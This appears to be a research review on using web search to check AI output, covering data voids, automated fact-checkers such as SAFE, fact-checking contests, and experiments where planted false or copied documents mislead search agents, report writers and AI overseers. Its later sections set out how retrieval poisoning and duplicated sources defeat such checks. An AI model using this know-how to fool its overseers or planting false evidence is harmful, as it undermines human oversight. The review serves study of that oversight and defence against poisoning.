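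A preliminary experiment offers some evidence that protocols work better when they present both sides. In the experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, without web access. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only talked to it scored 69%, while those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73%. The second group did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues read 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model had previously got the question wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the model's replies, or both. Contradictions would be harder to find in a system that lied consistently.

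### Beating a model without checking it

Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022. People who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped, but Recchia and colleagues found reason to doubt this in the transcripts. On factual questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, people did best when they sent no messages.

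Perhaps people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers and guesses among four options on the others, for a score of 55%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. By answering what they know and copying the rest, the person scores 76%, which beats both the model's score and their own unaided score, without detecting any of the model's errors. This strategy no longer beats the model once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

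The transcripts don't prove that people did this, since harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The explanation also doesn't cover everything that Bowman and colleagues found. In their other task, people had five minutes to answer questions about stories too long to finish reading in that time. The number of messages was about the same for right and wrong answers, yet people working with the model still did better than either the people or the model alone.

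### Searching for false news

The most extensive experiments on searching and false belief concern news. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked Americans whether the central claims of popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites were true. In most of the experiments, participants saw the articles within three days of publication, when fact-checking sites had often not yet covered them. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the truth.

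The table shows how much searching changed the share of participants who rated an article as true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent news | Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Recent news | Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. Articles from experiment 2, months later | Same people, before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
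| 4. COVID-19 news | Same people, before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. Recent news, with searches recorded | Separate groups | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first experiment, the share of people who believed a false article rose from roughly 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false".

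Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in every experiment, but it did not always make them worse at telling true articles from false ones. Belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones in the first and fifth experiments, but less in the three before-and-after experiments.

In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their top ten Google results. A rating service staffed by journalists supplied reliability scores for the sites. Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, and had no detectable effect among people who saw only very reliable ones. However, participants were not randomly assigned to see better or worse results, so other differences between them may explain part of the pattern.

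The fact-checkers often disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.42). Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effects were in the same direction as before, but in two of the four experiments they could have been due to chance.

Another series of preregistered experiments, *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news*, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both false and true news. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. They were already sceptical, so the searches may have strengthened their doubts.

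### How a claim steers its own check

One article in the fifth experiment warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. A reader who wants to check this may type the phrase into Google. Reliable outlets write about famine but seldom use the word "engineered", so the pages that best match the query tend to come from unreliable sites. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered". The reader then sees several sites making the same claim and takes their agreement as confirmation, although low-quality sites often copy one another.

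A *data void* is a topic or search term for which a search engine finds little credible material. Publishers can exploit one by repeating a distinctive phrase and encouraging readers to search for it.

About 9% of queries were an article's exact headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of the gap arose because the results included the article itself, but with that article excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reanalysed the data and found that the way people searched affected their trust in a false article more than whether they searched at all did.

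Confident believers might choose different queries from doubters, so it is hard to tell whether the query itself changes anyone's mind. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, assigned the queries at random. Some participants searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and others for "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' opinions differed by about 1.4 standard deviations. On five other topics, the difference ranged from 0.3 to 1.1. In a follow-up on caffeine, people saw identical results under different queries, and their opinions did not differ. The queries had therefore changed opinions only by changing which results people saw.

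People also slant their queries without intending to. When participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, those who thought it healthier tended to write queries that leaned towards its benefits (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had wanted to confirm what they believed. The conclusion and vocabulary of an AI system's answer may similarly slant the queries of someone who has just read it.

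### Which of these steps an AI overseer shares

An AI overseer searches the same web, so it can fall into the same data voids and count copied stories as separate sources.

Slanted wording can still shape the result if an overseer's search tool is a language model. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a Google search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" that returned an AI answer listing improved mood and concentration and reduced appetite and muscle tension. When asked about an invented "Jevin's theory of social echoes", two AI search products explained it confidently and supplied bogus references. Leung and Urminsky also showed people ChatGPT's answers to slanted queries. The answers acknowledged the opposing view, but people's opinions on three of the four topics still differed by about half a standard deviation, depending on which query's answer they saw.

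The wording of the query is the easiest step to change. A developer can make a grader write its query from the question alone, as TALE does for its first search, or require one search for evidence supporting an answer and another for evidence against it. People are harder to influence. According to Scientific American, pointing out the bias in people's search terms had only a small effect on their final opinions in Leung and Urminsky's studies. Changing the search engine to return broader results worked better, and participants found those results just as useful.

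A developer can also have a fresh copy of the model do the search without seeing the answer, whereas a person who has read an answer can't forget it. But hiding the answer has limits, because an overseer can't check whether a cited court case exists without knowing its name. Recchia and colleagues add that a judge who can guess what the system would say may be biased even without seeing the answer. This could easily happen when the overseer and the system it checks are copies of the same model.

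Making overseers more suspicious can also make them less accurate. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people could check a chatbot's answers with a web search. Those who judged a question too hard for the chatbot were less likely to agree with its answer. This helped them reject wrong answers, but they also rejected right ones and were less accurate overall.

It is less clear whether language models interpret search results better than people do. Recchia and colleagues tried to automate the checking, using the same kinds of question they had given people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a question, a version of SAFE (the fact-checker that Findeis and colleagues also adapted) checked the answer, and Claude then gave a final verdict. This did no better than asking a model the question directly. The procedure searched for the claims in the model's own answer, much as participants had searched for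 the claims in GPT-4's answers.

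## Fact-checking systems compared with professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers have published verdicts on tens of thousands of claims, so researchers can test an automated checker by comparing its verdicts with theirs. But a system with a search engine may find the published verdict and copy it, in which case its agreement with the fact-checkers is weak evidence of how it would handle a claim that nobody has checked. An overseer reviewing new output from an AI system mostly faces such unchecked claims.

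### From an answer to a verdict

Most systems that check long texts follow the same procedure. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) illustrates it with a chatbot's reply to a question about whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. The reply states that Jupiter is less dense and explains that Saturn contains more solid material. But it also gives densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn, which are correct and contradict its conclusion.

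1. **Split the text into claims.** A language model turns the reply into five statements that a reader could check separately. Splitting can lose the connections between them. Each density is correct on its own, and only the two together expose the error.
2. **Write queries.** The system writes two for each claim. Queries that repeat a claim's wording can lead to pages that share its mistake, as happened to people who searched for "engineered famine". Fang and Mackenzie use two queries to reduce this risk.
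3. **Retrieve pages.** Several search engines return short extracts. The decisive page may be missing or hidden behind a login, or the extract may leave out the sentence that matters.
4. **Decide.** The model reads the extracts and labels the claim "factual" or "not factual". It can misread them. With only two labels, it also has no way to report that it found nothing useful.
5. **Combine.** The system reports the share of claims that passed. The Jupiter reply scores 60%, although it gets the question wrong. A stricter rule accepts a reply only if every claim in it passes.

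On a test set of 50 chatbot replies, some accurate and some not, the system using GPT-5.2 correctly labeled 93% of claims and 82% of whole replies. A model that checked the replies from memory, after seeing three worked examples, correctly labeled 80% of claims and 64% of whole replies.

The evidence a search finds depends heavily on the queries. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report a small test on 20 real claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, searching with questions written by a model found it for 9, and searching with questions written by people found it for 16. A much longer list of queries found it for 19, but the researchers had built that list partly from the answers, which a working fact-checker would not have.

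A system can also find the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from the collection to the verdict. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the sentence refuted the claim, but entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic consistency check then found no passage supporting the claim and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

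In tests on small collections that held the right evidence, the system wrongly marked 34 claims "not enough information" after a single search. The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them, but it declined to decide on 15, and consistency checks overrode its definite verdict on the other 18. More searching could not have corrected these 33 errors. The model was small, at 9 billion parameters, but ten models from eight families also showed both kinds of failure when they all read the same evidence.

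### SAFE and the meaning of "supported"

The best-known version of this procedure is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. SAFE splits a long answer into single facts, sends several Google queries for each, and labels the fact "supported" or "not supported". On about 16,000 facts, its labels matched those of crowd workers 72% of the time. The researchers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

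These figures made SAFE popular, but they don't compare it with professional fact-checkers. The crowd workers were not specialists, and SAFE's own developers settled the disputed cases. A sample of disagreements also can't reveal mistakes that SAFE and the workers both made.

The main criticism is that SAFE's labels show whether search results support a claim, not whether the claim is true. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes two resulting errors. SAFE accepted a false claim that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards, because several repetitive extracts gave that impression. It also rejected a true claim because the extracts did not include the relevant detail. A rival procedure that sent one query and processed the top five results more carefully got both right, and agreed with human markers more often overall.

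Whether a fact counts as supported also depends on the source the system searches. *FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The number of supported facts per answer correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's count, and the number of unsupported facts at 0.82, so the choice of source made little difference on these topics. The weaker correlation for unsupported facts is consistent with that label partly reflecting gaps in the source. The fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues adapted from SAFE has the same limitation.

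### PolitiFact's claims, with search and with summaries

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 15 OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek models from 2024 and early 2025 would choose the same ratings. The models could also answer "not enough information". The claims dated from 2007 to October 2024, and the main comparison used 6,137 of them.

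Each model first checked the claims without help from the researchers, though those with built-in web search could use it. Then the researchers added curated evidence. They had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles and, for each claim, gave the models being tested the summaries that most resembled it, usually six.

The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the six ratings. The table shows the models that the researchers tested both with and without search. OpenAI's search versions are separate models, so those rows don't perfectly isolate the effect of search.

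| Model | Memory only | Web search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Reasoning models scored little better than ordinary ones, with an average gain of 0.06 in the cases where they improved. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered Gemini's. The Gemini models almost never cited a page, and DeVerna and colleagues suspect that they had trouble retrieving useful information. GPT-4o mini scored lower with both the summaries and open search than with the summaries alone.

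Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports that the summaries raised accuracy by 233% on average. That figure is the average relative increase in macro-F1, and it is large partly because most models started with low scores. GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.90, for example, is an increase of about 240%. With search, GPT-4o rose from 0.76 to 0.92 when given the same summaries, an increase of 21%. Stanford gives 0.90 as the best score, but 0.92 is slightly higher.

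A more serious objection is that the model could get the rating right by recognising the matching summary and copying its verdict. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of claims the six summaries included the one about that claim. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are held back by lack of access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. Their experiment can't establish this, because the right information included the answer. A test of reasoning would give the model the documents that PolitiFact's journalists consulted and withhold the article they wrote.

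Some models did poorly even at copying from the summaries, and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, scored only 0.38 when given six. The best system correctly labelled just 64% of the "Pants on fire" claims, perhaps because the search missed the matching summary more often for these claims. When the matching summary was missing, the models were also poor at recognising that they lacked the information to decide.

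Some of the gain from open search probably also came from looking up PolitiFact's published ratings. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its checks, without help from the curated collection. DeVerna and colleagues don't report separate scores for the checks that cited the article and those that didn't, so it is hard to know how well the model did when it had to work out the rating itself.

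Looking up published fact-checks is still useful because politicians repeat themselves and old rumours come back, and a careful article is a better source on a familiar claim than a model's guess. Matching a claim to a differently worded version of it also takes some skill. But an overseer that scores 0.92 by finding published verdicts may score far lower on a new statement from an AI system that no one has fact-checked yet.

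### Keeping the answer out of the evidence

Researchers who want to measure a fact-checking system's judgment have to hide the published verdicts from it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removes results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and asks the search engine only for pages older than the claim. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excludes well-known American fact-checking sites, along with any extract that contains a word such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". After these exclusions, the search found no evidence on 667 of the paper's PolitiFact claims. When few people have written about a claim, the fact-check may be the only useful page.

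The date of a fact-check matters because pages published later can reveal how a story ended. Lu and Setiawan (2026) note in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* that Facebook once removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory, then allowed them again in May 2021. A model checking the claim now can read the later debate, which nobody could do when the posts first appeared.

Lu and Setiawan measured how evidence newer than a claim affects accuracy on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence that human annotators found on the web. AVeriTeC's rules require the evidence to predate the claim, but 19% of the pages that Lu and Setiawan could date with some confidence (about 40% of the total) were newer. They did not check the dates by hand. A model judging claims as true or false was right 78.2% of the time when it saw only earlier pages and 84.4% when it saw pages of any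 date. They attributed 3.1 percentage points, about half the difference, to hindsight itself. The rest arose because the date filter left many claims with little or no evidence. On a second benchmark, where only about 4% of the evidence was newer than the claim, the difference was negligible.

Filtering pages can't remove what a model learned in training. To test for such memories, Lu and Setiawan had a model judge claims without evidence, first as written and then with placeholders instead of names. The share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, because most of the claims were false and the model now rejected nearly everything. They interpret the first drop as a sign that the model had memorised outcomes. A model whose training ended before the events showed the opposite pattern, which supports their interpretation. But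 some claims can't be checked once the names are removed, such as "Russia has developed a new vaccine" without the country's name, so part of the drop may have nothing to do with knowing the outcome.

### The AVeriTeC and FEVER competitions

The main public contests for these systems take place at the FEVER workshops, named after a 2018 dataset of claims about Wikipedia. Since 2024, the contests have used real claims taken from fact-checking articles. A system must find evidence and label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or subject to conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. It gets credit for a correct label only if its evidence covers enough of the evidence that human annotators found.

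| Contest | Test claims | Best score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, text | 1,215 | 63% | Any model; evidence scored by overlap in wording |
| 2025, text | 1,000 | 33.2% | Open models on one graphics card, about a minute per claim; a language model scores the evidence |
| 2026, text with images | 352 | 54.6% | Any model; a lower threshold for the evidence |

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, by Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), reported a score of 63%. The score fell to 33.2% a year later, but the organisers had changed the claims, the permitted models and the scoring method, so the drop does not mean that systems got worse. All three changed again in the 2026 contest, described in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* by Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), where the two best teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro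 and Gemini 3 Pro.

These scores also don't measure the share of correct verdicts. In 2025, human reviewers rated 79% of the evidence they examined as mostly or very relevant to the claim, but 41% as covering little or none of the annotators' evidence. A system can therefore receive no credit for a correct verdict if it reaches that verdict with good evidence from sources the annotators didn't use.

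For each claim in the 2025 contest, the organisers supplied a collection of about 1,000 web addresses and kept only pages available before the claim was made. In 2026 they also excluded fact-checking sites. Both collections included the pages the annotators had used, so the systems had an advantage over anyone searching the open web, where the decisive page may not exist.

The 2025 winner, described in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), was fairly simple. It retrieved ten passages with their surrounding text, up to 60,000 characters in all, and had a 14-billion-parameter model write the questions, answers and verdict in one go. Ullrich and Drchal credit the amount of text for much of their success. Letting the model reason first made almost no difference on the development claims (0.42 against 0.41), just as reasoning helped little on PolitiFact's claims. They acknowledge that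 a recent model may have seen some of the test claims in training.

In 2026, Cao and colleagues tested for this problem by splitting the claims at January 2025, when the training data for the winning system's model ended. The system scored 53% on 330 earlier claims and 73% on 22 later ones. Memory doesn't seem to have inflated its score, although 22 claims are too few to be sure.

### Claims that nobody has checked

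The contests take their claims from fact-checking articles, so a professional has investigated every one of them. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, took their claims from AI systems' answers instead. They put 85 questions to a pool of eleven models and split the 170 answers into 1,913 claims. These had no existing verdicts, so three professional annotators checked each one, for about $7.50 per claim. The annotators could use only sites on an approved list, which included government departments, universities, newspapers and listed companies but left out two fact-checking sites. About one in five of the claims they could settle was false.

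The researchers then tested six models as checkers, and all six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. If someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the direct answer matters far more than a side remark about hospital charges, but an ordinary average counts them equally. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the average mostly reflects the easier, less important ones. The Jupiter reply got 60% for the same reason.

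Scores also fell when the models had to find the relevant passage in a longer page or choose among several pages. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source themselves. This experiment is a much closer test of an overseer than the PolitiFact one, but its questions came from misleading stories that had already circulated on Japanese social media, so the models' training data may have included discussions of some of them.

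### When the evidence is divided

Fact-checking systems do worst on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. No system in the 2025 contest scored above 0.1 on these claims, and most scores in 2026 were close to zero. A team can still do well by ignoring these categories, because they are small and about two-thirds or more of the claims in each contest were false.

The human reviewers in 2025 read the evidence that systems had retrieved and chose a verdict themselves. Where they thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems had still declared the claim refuted 41% of the time and supported 30% of the time. The reviewers made only 198 usable ratings, but an overseer that accepts 30% of the claims for which it has inadequate evidence would produce many false acceptances.

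Researchers disagree about how to label disputed claims. Fang and Mackenzie's system tends to mark a claim "not factual" when its sources conflict. For example, it gave that label to a chatbot's statement that vaccines are engineered to produce better immunity than natural infection, because studies show mixed results. In *NewsBench* (2026), experienced fact-checkers labelled claims from AI answers about the news, and were told to mark a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicted it. They marked everything else "true", including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement, so the vaccine statement could count as true by their rules. A grader that scores well on *NewsBench* can spot clear falsehoods, but may still label one side of an unresolved dispute as true.

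Professional fact-checkers also disagree with each other, as those who rated recent news for Aslett and colleagues often did. A system can't agree with all of them, and a high score against one organisation's verdicts partly reflects that organisation's criteria.

### How much depends on the collection

Pavlíček and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how accuracy depends on the material searched, because they changed only that and kept the claims, model and search method the same. With small collections of evidence chosen by annotators, the system was right on 81% of the claims from FEVER, 74% from a harder version of it and 65% from AVeriTeC. When it had to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages, or the full archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. More elaborate search strategies, including an agent that chose its own searches,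 did not recover the loss.

The loss had different causes on the two datasets. On the Wikipedia claims, it came from those whose correct label was "not enough information". A search of 20 million passages nearly always returns something related, which may have led the model to give a verdict. On AVeriTeC, the archive often lacked the evidence. Of the 99 claims for which annotators cited web pages, only 39 had all those pages in the archive. The 65% score on AVeriTeC is also slightly below the 66% that a system would have scored by calling every claim false.

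In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), better evidence had an effect of similar size. Language models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with evidence chosen by annotators than with documents retrieved by a simple search. Retrieved documents helped on AVeriTeC, but on a set of climate claims the same model did worse with them than with the claim alone. The climate collection consisted of scientific abstracts, whose formal vocabulary matched the claims poorly. Good sources are therefore of limited use if the system can't find the right one. In *PASS-FC* (2025), performance peaked at ten extracts per query and then declined as irrelevant material accumulated.

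These experiments strongly support giving an overseer a well-chosen collection, at least when nobody has planted false pages in it. But the largest gains came from evidence already selected for the particular claim, or from an article that contained the verdict, so much of the credit belongs to the annotators and journalists who did that work. For a new claim, a developer can choose reliable sites in advance but can't know whether they contain the answer. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had pages from approved sites for all but two of their 1,913 claims, and still could not settle 29% of them.

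## Tests with false or conflicting evidence in the search results

The annotators and journalists who built those collections were trying to be accurate, but other researchers deliberately vary whether the information a model retrieves is true and measure how often its answer follows that information.

### When memory and a document disagree

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about matters such as drug doses and sports records. Each model answered from memory, then again with a document that might give a wrong answer. When its memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. GPT-4o led a popular chatbot ranking at the time, so general ability did not guarantee resistance to false documents. Ignoring documents would not have solved the problem, because both models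 also took the document's answer about 90% of the time when it was right and their memory was wrong.

Models resisted false documents more when they were confident in their own answer and when the document's figure was far from the correct one. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted a document that said 45 mg, but returned to its own answer of 20 mg when the document said 300 mg.

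In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models two real web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models tended to side with the passage that was more obviously about the question. Scientific references and a confident tone made little difference or counted against a passage. The models had instructions to use only the passages, so the test measured what persuades them, not what they would have concluded if they had also used their own knowledge. Still, search engines already rank results by relevance, so a model that judges them by relevance again adds no check on their credibility.

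### One false document

Later experiments use agents that run their own searches. *DRNOISE* (2026) sets 100 questions that an agent can answer only by combining records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and also delivered all its March shipments on time. Together, the certificates and delivery logs point to Brindle Components. In a second condition, the collection also contains one document that falsely names a different supplier. Each question has about 16 truthful records plus a large background collection, so the false document is a tiny share of what the agent can search.

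| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% | 6% | 61% |

GPT-5.4 found at least one truthful record in every run, but it stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it all the records together with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. It could weigh the evidence but usually collected too little of it.

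The test is hard because one document states the false answer outright, while the agent has to work out the true one. Adding a document that stated the true answer raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 63%, with the false one still present. An overseer may often face the harder version, without such a document, because nobody is likely to have published a refutation of a claim an AI system has only just made.

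In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long reports. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without false documents, but 54.7% did with one false document and 58.3% did with five. Five models, including the three that ran the agents, had already checked every one of these documents and identified it as misleading. The agents could therefore spot the falsehoods, but often failed to while writing a report. More capable models were not reliably safer. The weakest of the three adopted the false conclusion most often in one agent framework, and the strongest did so in the other.

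Smaller tests also found that false evidence misled AI agents, but the size of the effect varied. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), agents accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten search results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points.

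Even true pages can lower a model's score if they answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) measured an average loss of 5.9 points when such pages were added to the search results. On one benchmark, Tongyi Deep Research lost 17.3 points and Gemini 3 Flash only 3.3, although they had scored similarly without the added pages. In a sample of 100 questions, Tongyi opened at least one of the added pages on 74 and Gemini on 2.

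### Fact-checking as the false share rises

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, gave fact-checking systems three documents on each of 638 claims and made none, one, two or all three false. The systems chose one of six ratings for each claim. The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy, averaged over four kinds of false evidence.

| Method | No false documents | One of three | Two of three | All three |
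|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on all the documents | 50% | 41% | 24% | 8% |
| SAFE, which checks each fact separately | 49% | 25% | 17% | 4% |
| RAFTS, which builds arguments for and against | 52% | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| STEEL, which assesses evidence in stages | 54% | 41% | 33% | 18% |

STEEL leads because it resists documents that contain instructions to the model. Against the other three kinds of document, it did slightly worse than a single verdict. A single false document did the most harm to RAFTS, which resembles a debate conducted by one model. Many of RAFTS's errors were only one rating off, however, and its score fell from 83 to 65 on a scale that gives partial credit for a neighbouring rating.

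Checking facts separately did not help, presumably because each check used the same documents. Research on poisoning fact-checking systems, such as *Fact2Fiction* (2025), also indicates that planted evidence can change verdicts even when a system checks a claim part by part.

### Were any of these systems overseers?

Most of these experiments tested systems that answer questions, write reports or check public claims. Two came closer to the oversight of AI output.

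Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check the finished reports claim by claim and correct them. This agent could search, and it could still find the false documents. It lowered the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. This is the most direct test of an AI overseer whose search results include false evidence. The overseer helped, but with the weakest model most reports stayed wrong. The experiment measured only the final reports, so we don't know how many true statements the agent also removed.

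In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told 13 graders to mark generated answers by an answer key, which was sometimes false. The experiment did not include search. On science questions with randomly swapped keys, GPT-5 gave the mark that the key required 95% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 50% of the time, because it often overruled the key from memory. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to follow instructions. But when an overseer's key may be corrupt, overruling it from memory gives some protection, and following it as closely as GPT-5 did is a risk.

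None of these studies gave false search results to a debate judge or to a monitor watching an agent. The researchers also supplied the false material themselves, so the results don't show what the system being judged would do if it could supply its own.

### Why copies look like witnesses

Suppose a claim has a 25% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3, and each independent report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Three independent reports multiply the original odds by 27, which raises them to 9 to 1, or 90%. But if two of the three outlets reprinted the first report, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the chance is still 50%. A judge who counts the reprints as independent will wrongly put it at 90%.

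Copies are common even without an attempt to deceive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (*Copies Are Not Confirmations*, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. They then showed four judges reports of false claims about invented people, so the judges could not rely on memory. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each judge accepted.

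| Judge | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% (could be chance) | 0% |

With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted fewer false claims than it did from a single report without the note, but it also rejected every true claim. It seems to have treated the note as a warning, and was not really counting sources. When the three reports had different wording and no note, it accepted all the false claims.

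Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a text influenced models more than adding a source. The 13 open models they tested generally preferred a fact from a government agency to a conflicting one from a social media user. When the user's version appeared twice, all 13 switched to it, though no new source had been added. When two users shared a single copy of the text, the models still preferred the agency's version.

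A model may recognise that two reports share an origin and still count them as separate evidence. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.5 treated a second report of one kidney trial as independent confirmation in all five tests, although it recognised the common origin every time in separate tests. GPT-5.5 stopped making this error when told about the link, but a Qwen model continued to make it.

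### Telling the system to check

The simplest protection is an instruction to verify what the search returns. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to do this raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64–67%, but the researchers wrote them knowing what form the false document took. A general warning also cut the report-writing agents' share of false conclusions from 60–76% to 37–57%. Combining the warning with the second agent worked best for two of the three models, but for the third it worked worse than either measure alone.

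In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten shopping agents on a collection of pages, about 1% of which promoted products that do not exist. Warnings made the agents check more, but an agent that had already adopted a fake product seldom dropped it after checking. Agents also had more trouble recognising false pages that appeared to be backed by other evidence.

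### Weighting sources by reliability

A developer can also score sources before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed weight: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.40 for user posts. A journal article with a relevance of 0.5 then scores about 0.48 and ranks above a blog with a relevance of 0.8, which scores 0.40. This counteracts the preference for relevance that Wan and colleagues found. The researchers based the weights on their assumptions about health information and used no data to set them.

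*MIRAGE* (2026) combines the trust score of a site, from 0.20 to 0.90, with the number *n* of independent sources that support a claim. Leaving aside a small term for search rank, its score is

log(1 + *n*) + 0.5 × trust

One source with the highest trust gives 0.69 + 0.45 = 1.14, while two sources with the lowest trust give 1.10 + 0.10 = 1.20. By design, then, two poor sites that agree outweigh one excellent site. This is reasonable if the two sites are independent, but if one is an undetected copy of the other, a single poor source would outweigh the excellent one.

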